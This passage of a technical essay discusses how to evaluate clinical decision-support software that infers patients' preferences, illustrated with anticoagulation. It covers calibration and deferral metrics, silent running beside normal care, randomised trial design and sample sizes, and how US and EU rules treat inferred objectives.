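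On questions about values, patients can provide evidence that clinicians can't. An interviewer could ask patients like the new one how many clots they would accept to avoid a bleed, without showing them the system's estimate. Among patients for whom the system reported a 72% chance that *w* was below 3, about 72% should give an answer below 3. Their answers will contain errors too, and the test makes sense only if the system is meant to estimate patients' preferences, because a perfectly calibrated posterior for the doctors' aims could still fail it.

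The same reviews and interviews can test deferral. Suppose a system would give bad advice to 100 of 1,000 patients and defers 200 cases to clinicians. If it chose those cases at random, they would include about 20 of the 100 patients, and about 10% of the remaining 800 would still get bad advice. If the deferred cases included 70 of the 100, only 30 of the remaining 800, or about 4%, would. Repeating the calculation for different deferral rates shows how many errors each extra hour of clinicians' time prevents.

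An error count gives every error the same weight, so it helps to add up the harm as well. Wrongly treating the new anticoagulant patient when *w* is 8 causes a harm of 0.50, while wrongly withholding the drug when *w* is 2 causes a harm of 0.10. Deferring one case of the first kind therefore prevents as much harm as deferring five of the second.

The clinicians' decisions on the deferred cases matter too. If they chose wrongly for 50 of the 200 patients, there would be 80 errors in total, fewer than the 100 without deferral. If the cases were difficult and they chose wrongly for 80, the total would be 110. A system can therefore be good at finding the cases it would get wrong and still make care worse, if clinicians make more errors on those cases than it would have.

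These measures would expose the anticoagulant system that became wrongly certain after 10,000 past patients, because independent judges would find its advice wrong for patients like the new one. The system's own posterior can't be used to check that advice, because by that standard every one of those cases would count as correct.

### Running silently beside normal care

Yu and colleagues, Asoh and colleagues, and Benac and colleagues all used past clinical records. Roggeveen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that bedside decision support based on reinforcement learning was still far from reality. One next step is to run the software on current patients but hide its output from the staff, so that bad advice puts no patient at risk.

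Silent running shows problems that are hidden in a tidy research database. For example, a laboratory result that appears at 8:00 in the database may not have reached the ward until 10:00, so the software may have to advise without it. Silent running also shows how many cases the system would defer each day, whether the patients resemble those in the records, and how often the system's advice flips when a new measurement arrives.

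It can also test the inferred reward on decisions made after the system learned it. The wrongly certain anticoagulant system expects doctors to treat 88% of patients like the new one. Under its model, the probability that they leave the first three untreated is only 0.12³, or about 0.2%. If they do, those three decisions suggest an error that 10,000 records of low-risk patients could not reveal.

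The alarm works only if someone compares the predictions with the decisions, because the posterior is too concentrated for three new cases to change it noticeably.

Silent running can't show how advice changes clinicians' behaviour. Clinicians who see the advice may follow it too readily, ignore it, or use a displayed threshold to start a useful conversation with the patient.

### Randomised trials

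A randomised trial can measure those effects. To isolate the effect of reward uncertainty, one group could receive advice based on a single estimated reward function, and another could receive advice from the same software with its uncertainty, thresholds and deferrals. A third group with usual care would show whether either version helps at all. Comparing the software only with usual care would not be enough, since any benefit might come from better predictions or simple reminders. The trial may need to randomise whole wards, because a doctor who learns something from the advice for one patient may apply it to the next.

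The two versions of the software will often give the same recommendation, so a simple trial would need to be very large. Suppose 20% of patients have a serious complication, and the versions differ for one patient in ten. If handling the uncertainty reduces the rate to 15% among those patients, the rate across all patients falls only to 19.5%. By the standard formula, detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 100,000 patients per group, and more if the trial randomises wards instead of individual patients. A trial that runs both versions in the background and enrols only patients for whom they differ needs about 900 per group, though it has to screen roughly ten times as many.

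A trial that combines clots and bleeds into one outcome has to decide how bad each is relative to the other, which is what the software was trying to learn. Counting them as equally bad sets *w* to 1, and a system that correctly learned that its patients have *w* = 8 could then look worse than one that ignored their preferences. The trial should therefore report clots and bleeds separately, and could also score each patient's result using weights the patient gave before treatment. It can show how many clots and bleeds each version leads to, but patients still have to say which result they prefer.

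### What regulators ask for

Regulation depends heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, which for the anticoagulant system would sensibly include the weight on bleeding. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer says in its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. "Advises on anticoagulation" could satisfy that definition without mentioning any weight. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to covering inferred objectives. For high-risk systems, it requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, and technical documentation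 that states the main design assumptions and what the system is designed to optimise for. Under that wording, a manufacturer would have to disclose an inferred reward function, but could apparently do so with a single set of weights, because the wording doesn't require the manufacturer to state how uncertain the objective is.
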